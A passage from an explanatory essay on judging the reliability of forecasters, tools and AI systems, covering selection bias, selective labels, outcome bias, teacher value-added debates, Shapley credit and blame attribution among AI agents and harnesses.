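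The analyst doesn't know the true variance, but she can estimate it by subtracting the variance that luck would produce from the variance of the observed hit rates. If every source is guessing on ten questions, luck should produce a variance of 0.025, which is about what she will observe. The estimated true variance is then close to zero, so *B* is too, and the guesser with nine right gets an estimate close to 50%. With only three sources, this calculation is very unreliable, and she would be better off choosing a prior by hand.

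The same arithmetic explains regression to the mean. On average, tools that got nine of their first ten containers right will get only about 76% of the next ten right, and those that got four right will get about 60%, although the tools haven't changed. An analyst who complains to the vendors of the worst tools and praises the vendors of the best may easily conclude that complaints work and praise makes vendors careless.

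### Rare and expensive failures

A hit rate near 100% can hide the failures that matter most. If a tool fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100 uses, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 3%, so a clean record over 100 uses only rules out failure rates above roughly 3%, at 95% confidence. In general, the limit is about 3/*n*. Showing that a tool fails less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 uses without a failure.

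She also has to be sure she would have noticed a failure. If her checks catch only half of all failures, a clean record over 100 uses is compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

This is worse when rare failures are expensive. Suppose a tool saves $100 on 999 containers out of 1,000 and loses $200,000 on the other one. On average it loses her about $100 per container. But there is a 90% chance that she sees no disaster in the first 100 uses, and her record then shows a steady gain of $100 per container. If one disaster does happen in those 100 uses, her record shows an average loss of about $1,900, which is also far from the true average.

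Losses like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Quadrupling the number of results usually halves the error of an average, but this rule and Miller's standard errors are valid only if the losses have a finite variance, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack. For example, if the chance of a loss larger than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*^1.5, halving the error takes about eight times as many results.

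Squared loss on a probability can never exceed 1, so it avoids this problem, but only because it ignores how much each mistake costs. Leaving out the largest losses would also steady the average, but it would discard what she most needed to know. When disasters are rare, it seems wiser to limit what a single failure can cost, for example by insuring valuable containers, than to wait for the danger to show up in the record.

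### Questions that sources avoid, and sources that disappear

More results won't help if they come from the wrong cases. Suppose the analyst's colleague forecasts only the 40 routine containers and gets 38 right, while a tool forecasts all 100 and gets 85 right. The tool did slightly better on the routine containers, getting 39 right, but its overall accuracy is lower (85% against the colleague's 95%) because it also forecast the 60 difficult ones and got only 46 of those right.

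A fair comparison has to use those 40, and it doesn't measure how the colleague would do on the other 60. He may have been avoiding blame, but he may also have a good sense of when he doesn't know, which is useful. She could find out by asking him to forecast a few difficult containers chosen at random.

Whole sources can also go missing. In the standard example, mutual fund companies tend to close unsuccessful funds or merge them into others, so a list of today's funds leaves out many of the failures. Suppose 100 funds earn an average of 5% in a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the companies then close the worst 20. The remaining 80 averaged about 8.5% that year. Even if every published return were accurate, someone who studied only those 80 would overstate what an investor could have expected by about 3.5 points.

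Directories of tools have the same fault if they list only products still on sale. The analyst can avoid it in her own records by keeping every source she tried, including those she dropped. If she calculates the group average from only the sources she kept, it will be too high, and the shrinkage formula will pull her estimate for every new source towards it. Vendors who deliberately publish only their best results create a similar gap, but they also respond to her attempts to close it.

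### Outcomes that exist only for accepted cases

Sometimes a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this difficulty, with bail as its main example. When an American judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether the defendant comes back, but nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have done so.

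Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. Judges had released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. The 15.2% rate shouldn't be applied to the jailed defendants, since judges had jailed them partly because they seemed risky.

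When the algorithm and the judge disagree, the outcome is missing only if the algorithm would release somebody whom the judge jailed. If the judge released somebody whom the algorithm would jail, the outcome is on record.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using differences between judges. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers can therefore start with the defendants whom lenient judges released and have the algorithm choose the riskiest to jail until the jailing rate matches that of the strict judges. All the outcomes this requires are on record. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this method contraction.

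Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter judges jailed a share of defendants that was 13.0 percentage points higher and reduced missed court appearances by 18.7%. If they had jailed the same number of defendants, starting with those the algorithm rated riskiest, the reduction would have been 32.9%. This is strong evidence that the judges were ranking defendants' risk badly, and not just tolerating more risk than the algorithm.

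A larger claim in the paper depends on an additional assumption. If the algorithm made every decision and jailed as many people as the judges did, it would reduce missed appearances by an estimated 24.7%. But it would release some people the judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues estimated their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. These estimates would be wrong if judges saw something relevant that the files left out, such as a defendant's manner in court. The result held under fairly extreme assumptions about such information, but the comparison between lenient and strict judges deserves more confidence.

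The same problem arises in lending. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls working with a company that wanted to test an AI system on loan applications its officers had already decided. The repayment data covered only the applicants the officers had approved.

Without further assumptions, such data can give only a range for the AI system's default rate. Suppose the system would approve 600 applicants. The officers approved 550 of them, of whom 55 defaulted, and refused the other 50. The rate is then between 9.2%, if all 50 would have repaid, and 17.5%, if all 50 would have defaulted. The range widens with the number of applicants the system would approve but the officers refused, so a system that would approve few such applicants is easier to test.

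*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes an experiment that gives an exact comparison, at least between officers who have AI advice and officers who don't. The researchers decide at random which cases come with advice, and a human still makes every decision. Suppose there are 500 applicants in each group:

| | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
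| Without advice | 270 | 30 | 200 |
| With advice | 295 | 25 | 180 |

Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, but because the split was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay. If 25 more of them got loans in the second group, 25 fewer were mistakenly refused there. Apart from sampling error, the advice therefore prevented five bad loans and 25 mistaken refusals.

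### Weighting by inverse probability

An analyst can correct the record directly when every case has some known chance of entering it. Suppose she checks a tool's forecasts for all 100 urgent containers but, to save time, for only a random tenth of 900 routine ones. The tool was right on 60 of the urgent containers and 81 of the 90 routine ones, so its raw hit rate is 141 out of 190, or 74%.

That figure gives urgent containers far too much influence. To fix this, she weights each result by one divided by its chance of being checked. An urgent result counts once, and a routine result counts ten times because it represents ten routine containers. The weighted total is 60 + 810 = 870 right out of 1,000, or 87%.

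The correction makes the estimate less precise. Dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights gives a common measure of how many equally weighted results a weighted sample is equivalent to. By this measure, the 190 results she checked are equivalent to about 110.

*PinSieve* (2026) describes a deployed AI system that uses the method while screening content for quality. Items the system escalates usually get a label, but most of the items it passes never do. Its operators therefore audit some passed items, record each item's chance of being audited, and weight the results by the inverse of that chance. This lets them estimate how many bad items the system passes. They also cap extreme weights, since an item with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an audit would otherwise count as a thousand items.

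The method fails when some cases have no chance of entering the record. If she never checks containers that arrive at night, she can't learn about them by reweighting the daytime results. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* that the data may not determine the quantity being estimated unless every kind of case has some chance of being observed, a condition statisticians call positivity.

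De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that positivity rarely holds when experts' decisions determine which outcomes are observed. They studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls to investigate. If experienced workers always dismiss a certain kind of call, positivity fails because the data contain no outcomes for that kind of call.

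They suggest accepting the workers' judgement in those cases. When a model estimated the chance of an investigation at below 5%, they recorded the call as low-risk, as if they had observed that outcome. This made little difference to overall performance in the real data, because workers dismissed few calls so consistently. In partly simulated data with many such calls, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on them, and an ordinary test on observed cases didn't reveal the problem.

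This is sensible when the experts agree because they know the answer, but if they share a mistaken belief, the method teaches it to the model. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is more careful with patients whose treatment prevented anyone from observing whether they would recover. It uses experts' guesses about those patients but scores them separately from patients with known outcomes.

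Weighting can also fail when every case has a chance of appearing, if the analyst doesn't know what affected that chance. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a simulation in which weighting patients by the one recorded feature that influenced testing made no difference to a model's large errors. Weighting by both causes of testing helped substantially, but a researcher with real data may have no record of the second.

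*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from tests of whether a language model's answers follow its written reasoning. Scoring only the problems the model solved correctly made it look about 7 percentage points more faithful than scoring all of them did. Weighting by the number of reasoning steps removed 23% of that gap, and a more flexible version removed 34%. The analyst should therefore treat a weighted estimate as an improvement on the raw one, but not assume the bias is gone.

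### METR's second productivity trial

METR ran into selection effects in its second trial, which began in August 2025 and followed one that had found developers 19% slower with AI tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. As before, developers described each task before learning whether they could use AI on it.

By then many developers relied on AI agents, and some refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without them. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

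Random assignment can't fix this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. Suppose AI shortens 60 of a developer's tasks by 5% and another 40 by 50%, for an average of 23%. If the developer holds back 30 of the second kind, the average over the remaining tasks is only about 11%. The experiment can measure that 11% perfectly and still be far from the 23% people want to know. Weighting can't correct for the missing tasks if nobody submits any of that kind.

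Other factors probably added to the problem. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people with better uses for their time. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

In the raw results, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown, running from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones where people expected the most from AI, but it calls the data very weak evidence about how much larger.

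An independent reanalysis supports the direction of that argument. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the kind of tasks that developers were withholding do seem to benefit more. But the reanalysis covers only submitted tasks, and the withheld ones may differ even more.

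METR is considering several new designs. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept the rules. Giving everyone a fixed set of tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, though the tasks might be less like their ordinary work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but METR expects this to put off even more of the people who dislike working without AI and to make effects harder to detect. Fixed tasks seem the best way to stop developers withholding work, provided that enough keen AI users still take part.

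### Outcomes that arrive late

Some results are missing only because they haven't happened yet. Suppose the analyst is scoring forecasts of how many days late each container will be. If she checks after a week and scores only the containers that have arrived, she leaves out the worst delays, and a source that always predicts no delay will look much better than it is. She should wait until nearly all the containers from a given week have arrived, and count any still at sea as at least as late as they already are.

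When outcomes take a long time, a source can change so much before its results are in that its record is useless. In the child-welfare data, the outcome was whether a child was placed outside the home within 730 days of the call. A software vendor may replace its model several times in those two years.

A proxy, meaning a quick measure that stands in for a slow outcome, can favor the wrong source. Suppose two tools recommend carriers for chilled food, and claims for spoiled goods take a year to settle. In the meantime, an analyst scores the tools by on-time arrival. The first tool gets 95% of its loads there on time and the second 88%, so she gives the first more weight. A year later she learns that 6% of the first tool's loads had spoiled, compared with 2% of the second's, because the first had been recommending fast carriers with poor refrigeration.

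On-time arrival might still be a good proxy across carriers in general, since delays spoil food. But she needs more than a correlation. The proxy has to reflect the ways the sources differ, and here it missed refrigeration. A similar problem arose in medicine, when doctors gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial found that patients taking them died more often than patients on a placebo.

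Even an outcome that takes two years may be a proxy. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that hotline workers consider more kinds of harm than removal from the home. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) treats the use of a proxy as a separate problem from selective labels, because it would remain even if every outcome were recorded.

The analyst can use a proxy more safely if she follows a random sample of each tool's loads until the claims settle. Until she has those results, she should adjust her weights only partway in response to a good on-time record. If the tools rank differently on spoilage than on on-time delivery, she should go back to weighting them by spoilage, even though that leaves her with far fewer results.

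## Who gets the credit when an outcome has many causes?

Even a complete and fair record of outcomes doesn't show which source was responsible for them. Suppose a tool recommends a carrier to an analyst who is shipping a container of fruit, and the fruit arrives three days late. A storm may have held up the ship. Fruit may need an inspection that would make it late with any carrier. A colleague may have filled in the customs form wrongly, or the analyst may have booked a cheaper service than the tool recommended. Before she counts the delay against the tool, she has to allow for luck, the difficulty of the case, other people's work and her own use of the advice.

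### Good decisions that turn out badly

People find it hard to allow for luck, even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge a series of medical decisions. In one, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

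Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in their research afterwards whether outcomes should count in such judgements. Seven said no, but they had still given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

In another of their experiments, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, and the students knew that a fair roulette wheel would decide the gamble. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he turned it down. They rated his choice to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

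The original samples were small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) replicated the effect with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version of the heart case. Success raised the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the patient or the doctor had made the decision. It raised them by 0.64 even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

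Outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. Suppose half of the surgeons in a city operate only on patients with an 8% risk of dying, and the other half operate on patients with a 30% risk, for whom surgery is a mistake. For someone who can't see the medical files, the death of a surgeon's latest patient raises the chance that this surgeon takes bad risks from 50% to 79%. But if the file shows that the risk was 8%, the death is no evidence against the decision. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive people about what they knew, as vendors often do.

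When the analyst can see a source's reasons, she may need far fewer results if she judges those reasons too. Suppose one tool always picks a route that is on time 92% of the time, and another always picks a route that is on time 85% of the time. She would need about 320 containers for each tool to detect that difference from arrivals alone. If she has the port's figures for both routes, she can tell which tool chose better from one recommendation from each.

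But someone has to understand the reasons, which takes time and expertise that a novice may not have. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three specialists spent 84 hours working out what went wrong in 184 failed runs of AI systems, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers.

A source can also write persuasive reasons for a bad decision. The analyst could guard against this by rating the reasons before anyone knows the outcome, then checking over many cases whether decisions with higher-rated reasons turned out better. If they didn't, she may have been rating how well the reasons were written.

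### Easy cases and hard cases

The analyst can allow for difficulty by comparing each source's results with those she would expect from an average source on the same cases. Suppose carriers on average deliver 90% of machinery on time but only 60% of food. A food specialist takes 80 loads of food and 20 of machinery. An average carrier would deliver 66 of these on time, and the food specialist delivers 72. A machinery specialist takes 80 loads of machinery and 20 of food. An average carrier would deliver 84 of these on time, and the machinery specialist delivers 82. The machinery specialist has the better raw record, but it delivered two fewer loads on time than expected, while the food specialist delivered six more.

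The adjustment covers only differences she has recorded. If shippers with unusually well-packed food prefer the food specialist, the specialist gets credit for their packing.

Economists have argued at length about how much credit teachers should get for their pupils' results. A teacher's value-added is how much better her pupils do in end-of-year tests than their earlier scores and other recorded characteristics would predict. The usual calculation has four steps.

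1. Predict each pupil's score from earlier scores and facts such as family poverty.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score.
3. Average these differences over the teacher's class.
4. Combine several years, and shrink the result towards the average to allow for luck.

Some teachers may get easier pupils every year, in ways the data don't show. More years of data will average out luck and one-off oddities in a class, but not a lasting advantage like this. A teacher whose pupils always have unusually helpful parents will keep looking better than she is.

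The economist Jesse Rothstein devised a test for this in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010). Fifth-grade teachers can't affect what their pupils learned in fourth grade, so if a value-added model shows such an effect, it must reflect something about which pupils they get. Rothstein tried three widely used models on data from North Carolina, and all three failed, showing large "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains.

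This is good evidence that schools were sorting pupils in ways that violated the models' assumptions, but we can't infer from it how wrong the estimates of teachers' real effects were. For example, sorting pupils by their past scores does little harm if the model accounts for those scores.

To measure the error, researchers need classes that change teachers for reasons unrelated to the pupils. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) used staff changes, drawing on records for more than one million children. If a fourth-grade teacher with high value-added moves to another school, the next fourth-graders at her old school will have weaker teachers on average. If value-added measures teachers' effects correctly, the grade's scores should fall by the predicted amount. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated each teacher's value-added without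 using the two years they were comparing.

In New York City, scores changed by about 96% of the predicted amount. Chetty and colleagues call the 4% shortfall "forecast bias", and it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got an equally close match. He then checked the same pupils' scores from the year before they had these teachers. Those scores should have been unrelated to the staff changes, but they moved by 14% of the predicted amount. Grades that gained better teachers also seemed to have gained better-prepared pupils. After allowing for this, he put the forecast bias at around 15%.

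Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) reply in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* that his check would find a connection even if the method were sound, because value-added is itself calculated from past test scores. Suppose a teacher moves from fourth to fifth grade with her pupils. A lucky year in fourth grade raises both the pupils' earlier scores and her value-added. When Chetty and colleagues excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the connection in New York fell from 17% to a statistically insignificant 5%, and their estimate of forecast bias hardly changed.

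This doesn't fully answer Rothstein. He found a similar connection after replacing the earlier test scores with predictions from facts such as ethnicity and free school lunches, which a lucky year can't affect. Chetty and colleagues found no such connection in New York. So the mechanical explanation seems to account for much of the pattern, but perhaps not all of it in North Carolina.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Chetty and colleagues point out that, under every estimate, at least 86% of the differences in value-added reflect teachers' real effects. Whether the figure is 86% or 96%, a school district would reach much the same conclusion about whether choosing teachers by value-added would raise average scores.

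A teacher who might lose her job over her score needs to know something else, which is how far that one score could be wrong. Suppose teachers' true effects have a variance of 1, the lasting errors from sorting have a variance of *b*², and the covariance between the two is *c*. The share of predicted differences that is real is then

(1 + *c*) / (1 + *b*² + 2*c*)

If better teachers tend to get harder classes, *c* is negative. With *b* = 0.3 and *c* = −0.09, a correlation of −0.3, the formula gives exactly 1. This means no forecast bias, yet the errors in individual scores would typically be about 30% as large as the differences between teachers. Chetty and colleagues agree that their method doesn't measure these errors. Rothstein puts their variance at 10% to 35% of the variance of teachers' true effects, but the figure depends on the assumed correlation.

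The analyst can therefore use adjusted records to decide which kinds of carrier deserve more business, but she should be slower to drop a single carrier with an unusual mix of cargo.

### Leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value

When several sources produce an answer together, no source has a separate result by which to adjust its weight. Leave-one-out credit measures a source's contribution by removing it and seeing how much worse the answer gets, but this can be badly misleading.

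Suppose the analyst's system uses three sources. A and B are rival ship-tracking services with the same data. C is a program that works out a customs date from a ship's arrival time, so it is useless without A or B.

| Sources in use | System's score |
|---|---|
| None, or C alone | 0 |
| A, B or both, without C | 60 |
| A, B or both, with C | 90 |

Removing either A or B alone from the full system doesn't change the score, because both supply the same data. Removing C lowers it by 30 points. The leave-one-out credits for A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and 30. If the analyst cancelled both tracking services, A and B, because they received no credit, her score would fall from 90 to zero.

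In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a total among its contributors. If sources are added one at a time, the amount each one raises the score depends on the order. A source's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
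| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 20 |

Shapley proved that no other division satisfies these four conditions:

- the credits add up to the total
- interchangeable sources get equal credit
- a source that never changes the score gets nothing
- if the score is the sum of two parts, such as one for food and one for machinery, each source's credit is the sum of its credits for the parts.

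These seem like reasonable conditions for sharing out a payment, but the analyst can't use them to decide what to cancel. A has a Shapley value of 35, yet she could cancel it without losing anything as long as she keeps B. Leave-one-out credit is the right measure for that decision, provided she recalculates it after each cancellation. If she cancels B, A's leave-one-out credit rises from 0 to 90.

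The Shapley value doesn't measure quality either. Without B, A's value would be 75 and C's would be 15. When B enters the market, A's value drops to 35 and C's rises to 20, although neither A nor C has changed.

The calculation also needs a score for every group of sources, including groups that nobody would use. With *n* sources there are 2^*n* groups, or 1,024 for ten sources and over a million for twenty. Leave-one-out credit for twenty sources needs only 21 scores.

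She can reduce the number of scores she needs by sampling random orders. In the example above, A's contribution has a standard deviation of about 36 points across the six orders, so 100 random orders would estimate its value with a standard error of 3.6 points. With twenty sources, 1,000 random orders need at most about 20,000 scores. That takes little computation if each score only requires averaging stored forecasts, but a great deal if each requires running a team of AI agents again.

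### What a forecaster adds to a crowd

Leave-one-out credit is easy to apply to forecasting crowds, because anyone with the stored forecasts can recalculate the average without a given person. Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, define a forecaster's contribution as the crowd's average score with her minus its average score without her. They convert the Brier score to a scale from 0 to 100, on which someone who always says 50% gets 75.

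Suppose nine people give an event a 20% chance, and it happens. Their average forecast scores 36. A tenth person who says 70% raises the average forecast to 25% and the score to about 44. Her contribution is nearly 8 points, even though her forecast wasn't especially good, because everyone else's was much worse.

Budescu and Chen tested this on 104 current events from a volunteer forecasting site, using forecasts from the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions. They ignored everyone with a negative contribution and weighted the rest, about 220 people, in proportion to their contributions. They calculated the weights for each event from the other events.

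| How the forecasters are weighted | Average score |
|---|---|
| By contribution | 88.3 |
| Equally, among positive contributors | 86.5 |
| Equally, among all 420 | 83.7 |
| By past score, among about 220 of the best | 80.1 |
| By past score, among all 420 | 77.4 |

About 60% of the gain over equal weights came from leaving out the people who made the crowd worse, and the rest came from weighting the others.

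In a stricter test on 90 later events, Budescu and Chen updated the weights as each event was resolved. Contribution weights beat equal weights on 71 of the events but did worse on economic questions, scoring 78.6 against 83.7.

Weighting people by their contributions may work better than weighting them by past scores partly because people chose which questions to answer, and a contribution compares each person with others on the same question. But this can't be the whole explanation, because weights proportional to past scores would have been fairly close to equal and could hardly have done six points worse than equal weights. The result probably also depends on how Budescu and Chen turned scores into weights, so their comparison of contribution weights with equal weights is more informative than their comparison with past-score weights.

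A contribution measures how useful someone is to a particular crowd, which isn't the same as accuracy. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and nine people say 50%. A tenth person who correctly says 70% lowers the crowd's expected squared loss by 0.0076. If he says 100% instead, he lowers it by 0.0175, because the others were too cautious and his exaggeration pulls the average closer to 70%. An analyst who needs a single forecaster should still choose the one who said 70%.

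### Blame among AI agents

Dividing credit is harder among AI agents that pass work to one another, since removing one agent changes what all the later ones do. Researchers have mostly looked for the mistake that made a run fail. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, they blame the earliest.

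In a 2025 study, researchers asked language models to find the responsible agent and the decisive step in failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) presents a newer benchmark with 220 failed runs from three systems. Its logs include the instructions and messages each agent received, whereas the older dataset's logs contained only what each agent wrote. The table shows average accuracy for a method that searches the logs.

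| What the method can use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full logs, and re-running the system from a suspected step | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Good records clearly help, and re-running the system helps a little more with finding the step. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which are no longer current, so newer models may well do better. The methods were also given the correct answer to the original task. Without it, the best averages fell to 60.6% for finding the agent and 27.6% for finding the step.

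Accuracy here means agreement with human experts, whose answers depend on the rule they use to assign blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Zhang and colleagues blame the agent that invented the fact, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have been saved until the checker missed the error.

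Neither rule is enough for setting weights. Suppose the writing agent makes an error in 20% of runs and the checker catches 90% of errors, so 2% of runs fail. Halving either the writer's errors or the checker's misses would halve the failures. Counting every failure against the checker would leave the writer with a clean record, even though it makes errors in a fifth of its runs. The analyst would do better to record separately how often the writer makes errors and how often the checker catches them.

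Mistaken blame also makes agents look more alike. Suppose three agents really cause 60, 30 and 10 of 100 failures. A method that identifies the right agent two-thirds of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, will on average assign them about 47, 32 and 22 failures. The order is right, but the most reliable agent appears to cause more than twice as many failures as it does. Collecting more failures won't correct this, because the distortion doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

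### A model and its harness

A language model's score can also have more than one cause, because models usually run inside a harness, the software that passes them information and controls what they can remember. The ARC-AGI-3 test has AI systems play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 report from ARC Prize, which runs the test, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

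The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every developer's models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories. The two runs also used different amounts of reasoning, so the fairest comparisons are within each row of this table.

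| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum reasoning effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 35.9 points. The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the harness. Going from no reasoning to the maximum adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter, where there is hardly any room left to improve.

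Many people ignored this when they compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the widely shared scores were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, but Sol's came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

In the Standard harness, Astra beat Sol by 54.9 points, so the newer model deserves a good deal of the credit. To divide the credit properly, we would also need Sol's score in the Provider Adapter on the same games. If it were 25%, the Shapley values for the improvement from 7.8% to 98.6% would be about 64 points for the model and 27 for the harness.

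Some evidence suggests that Sol would have improved too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI's harness retained Sol's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI ran that test itself, on a different set of games, so the 38.3% can't simply be used as the missing score.

The analyst should give weight to results from the combination of model and software she will use. If her software discards the model's reasoning after every step, a score from a harness that preserves it is a poor guide to the performance she'll get.

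### What the user did with the advice

The analyst is also part of the system and can waste good advice. She can check whether she does this by writing down her own answer before she sees the tool's, as the subjects did in the speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues.

Suppose she does this for 100 containers, with yes-or-no forecasts, and disagrees with the tool on 20 of them. The tool is right on 15 of those and she is right on 5. If she had always switched to the tool's answer, she would have got ten more forecasts right. But she switches on only eight, and the tool is right on four of them. She gains four correct answers and loses four, so her total doesn't change. She missed the gain of ten because she chose badly when to follow the tool.

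Her final accuracy and the tool's accuracy together show that she should keep the tool and change how she uses it. If she looked only at her final accuracy, she might conclude that the tool was useless and cancel it, and if she looked only at the tool's accuracy, she might think it was helping her.

If the tool predicts that a container will be late and she pays the broker to hurry it through, she can't fairly score that forecast by when the container arrives. She would do better to ask for two forecasts, one if she does nothing and one if she pays the broker, and score only the one that matches what she did. But she'll tend to pay for the containers that look most likely to be late, so the scored forecasts won't be a fair sample of either kind.

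### When to swap or randomise

Many of these disputes depend on what would have happened with a different source. The analyst can sometimes find out by rerunning the case with one source changed. This works well with software, and it eliminates differences in difficulty because the case is the same.

Luck can still affect the outcome, particularly with AI agents, which may behave differently on each run. Suppose a run failed, she corrects a step that looks wrong, and the new run succeeds. That success is weak evidence for the correction if 40% of runs would have succeeded without it. She should re-run the case perhaps ten times with the correction and ten times without it. Nine successes with the correction and four without would be reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the step mattered.

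A container makes its journey only once, so she has to compare carriers using different containers. If she assigns each container by coin toss, both carriers will get a similar mix of easy and hard loads, including differences she never thought to record. A value-added adjustment can't guarantee that. She still needs enough containers for luck to average out.

Randomising can also separate the contributions of sources that work together. For every new container, she could toss a separate coin for each of the sources A, B and C to decide whether to use it. Each container then provides evidence about all three. On average, adding A would raise the score by 37.5 points, adding B by 37.5 and adding C by 22.5. These figures differ slightly from the Shapley values, and add up to more than 90, because coin tosses weight the possible groups of sources differently than Shapley values do. If she also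 compares the eight possible groups with one another, she'll see that A and B can replace each other and that C raises the score only when A or B is also used.

In an experiment like this, an eighth of her containers would get no forecast and another eighth would get only C's useless one, so she should try it where mistakes would do little harm. The experiment also goes wrong if the containers affect each other, for example if hurrying one through customs pushes others back in the queue. And its results don't cover cases that people withhold from it, as METR found with its developers.

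Randomised trials measure average effects, which may not settle who was to blame for a particular failure. Suppose a large trial shows that one carrier is late 10% of the time and its rival 5%. If one of the slower carrier's containers arrives late, the rival might have delivered it late too. The trial shows that somewhere between 50% and 100% of the slower carrier's late containers would have arrived on time with the rival, but it can't show which ones. The difference between 10% and 5% is enough for setting weights, but a customer who wants the carrier to pay for this particular delay will have to find out what happened on the journey.

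## What happens when weights influence the next results?

The analyst's weights determine which carriers she books and which forecasts she acts on, so they also affect what goes into next month's records. An early mistake can therefore produce evidence that seems to confirm it. This can happen in several ways, which need different remedies.

### Sources that never get a second chance

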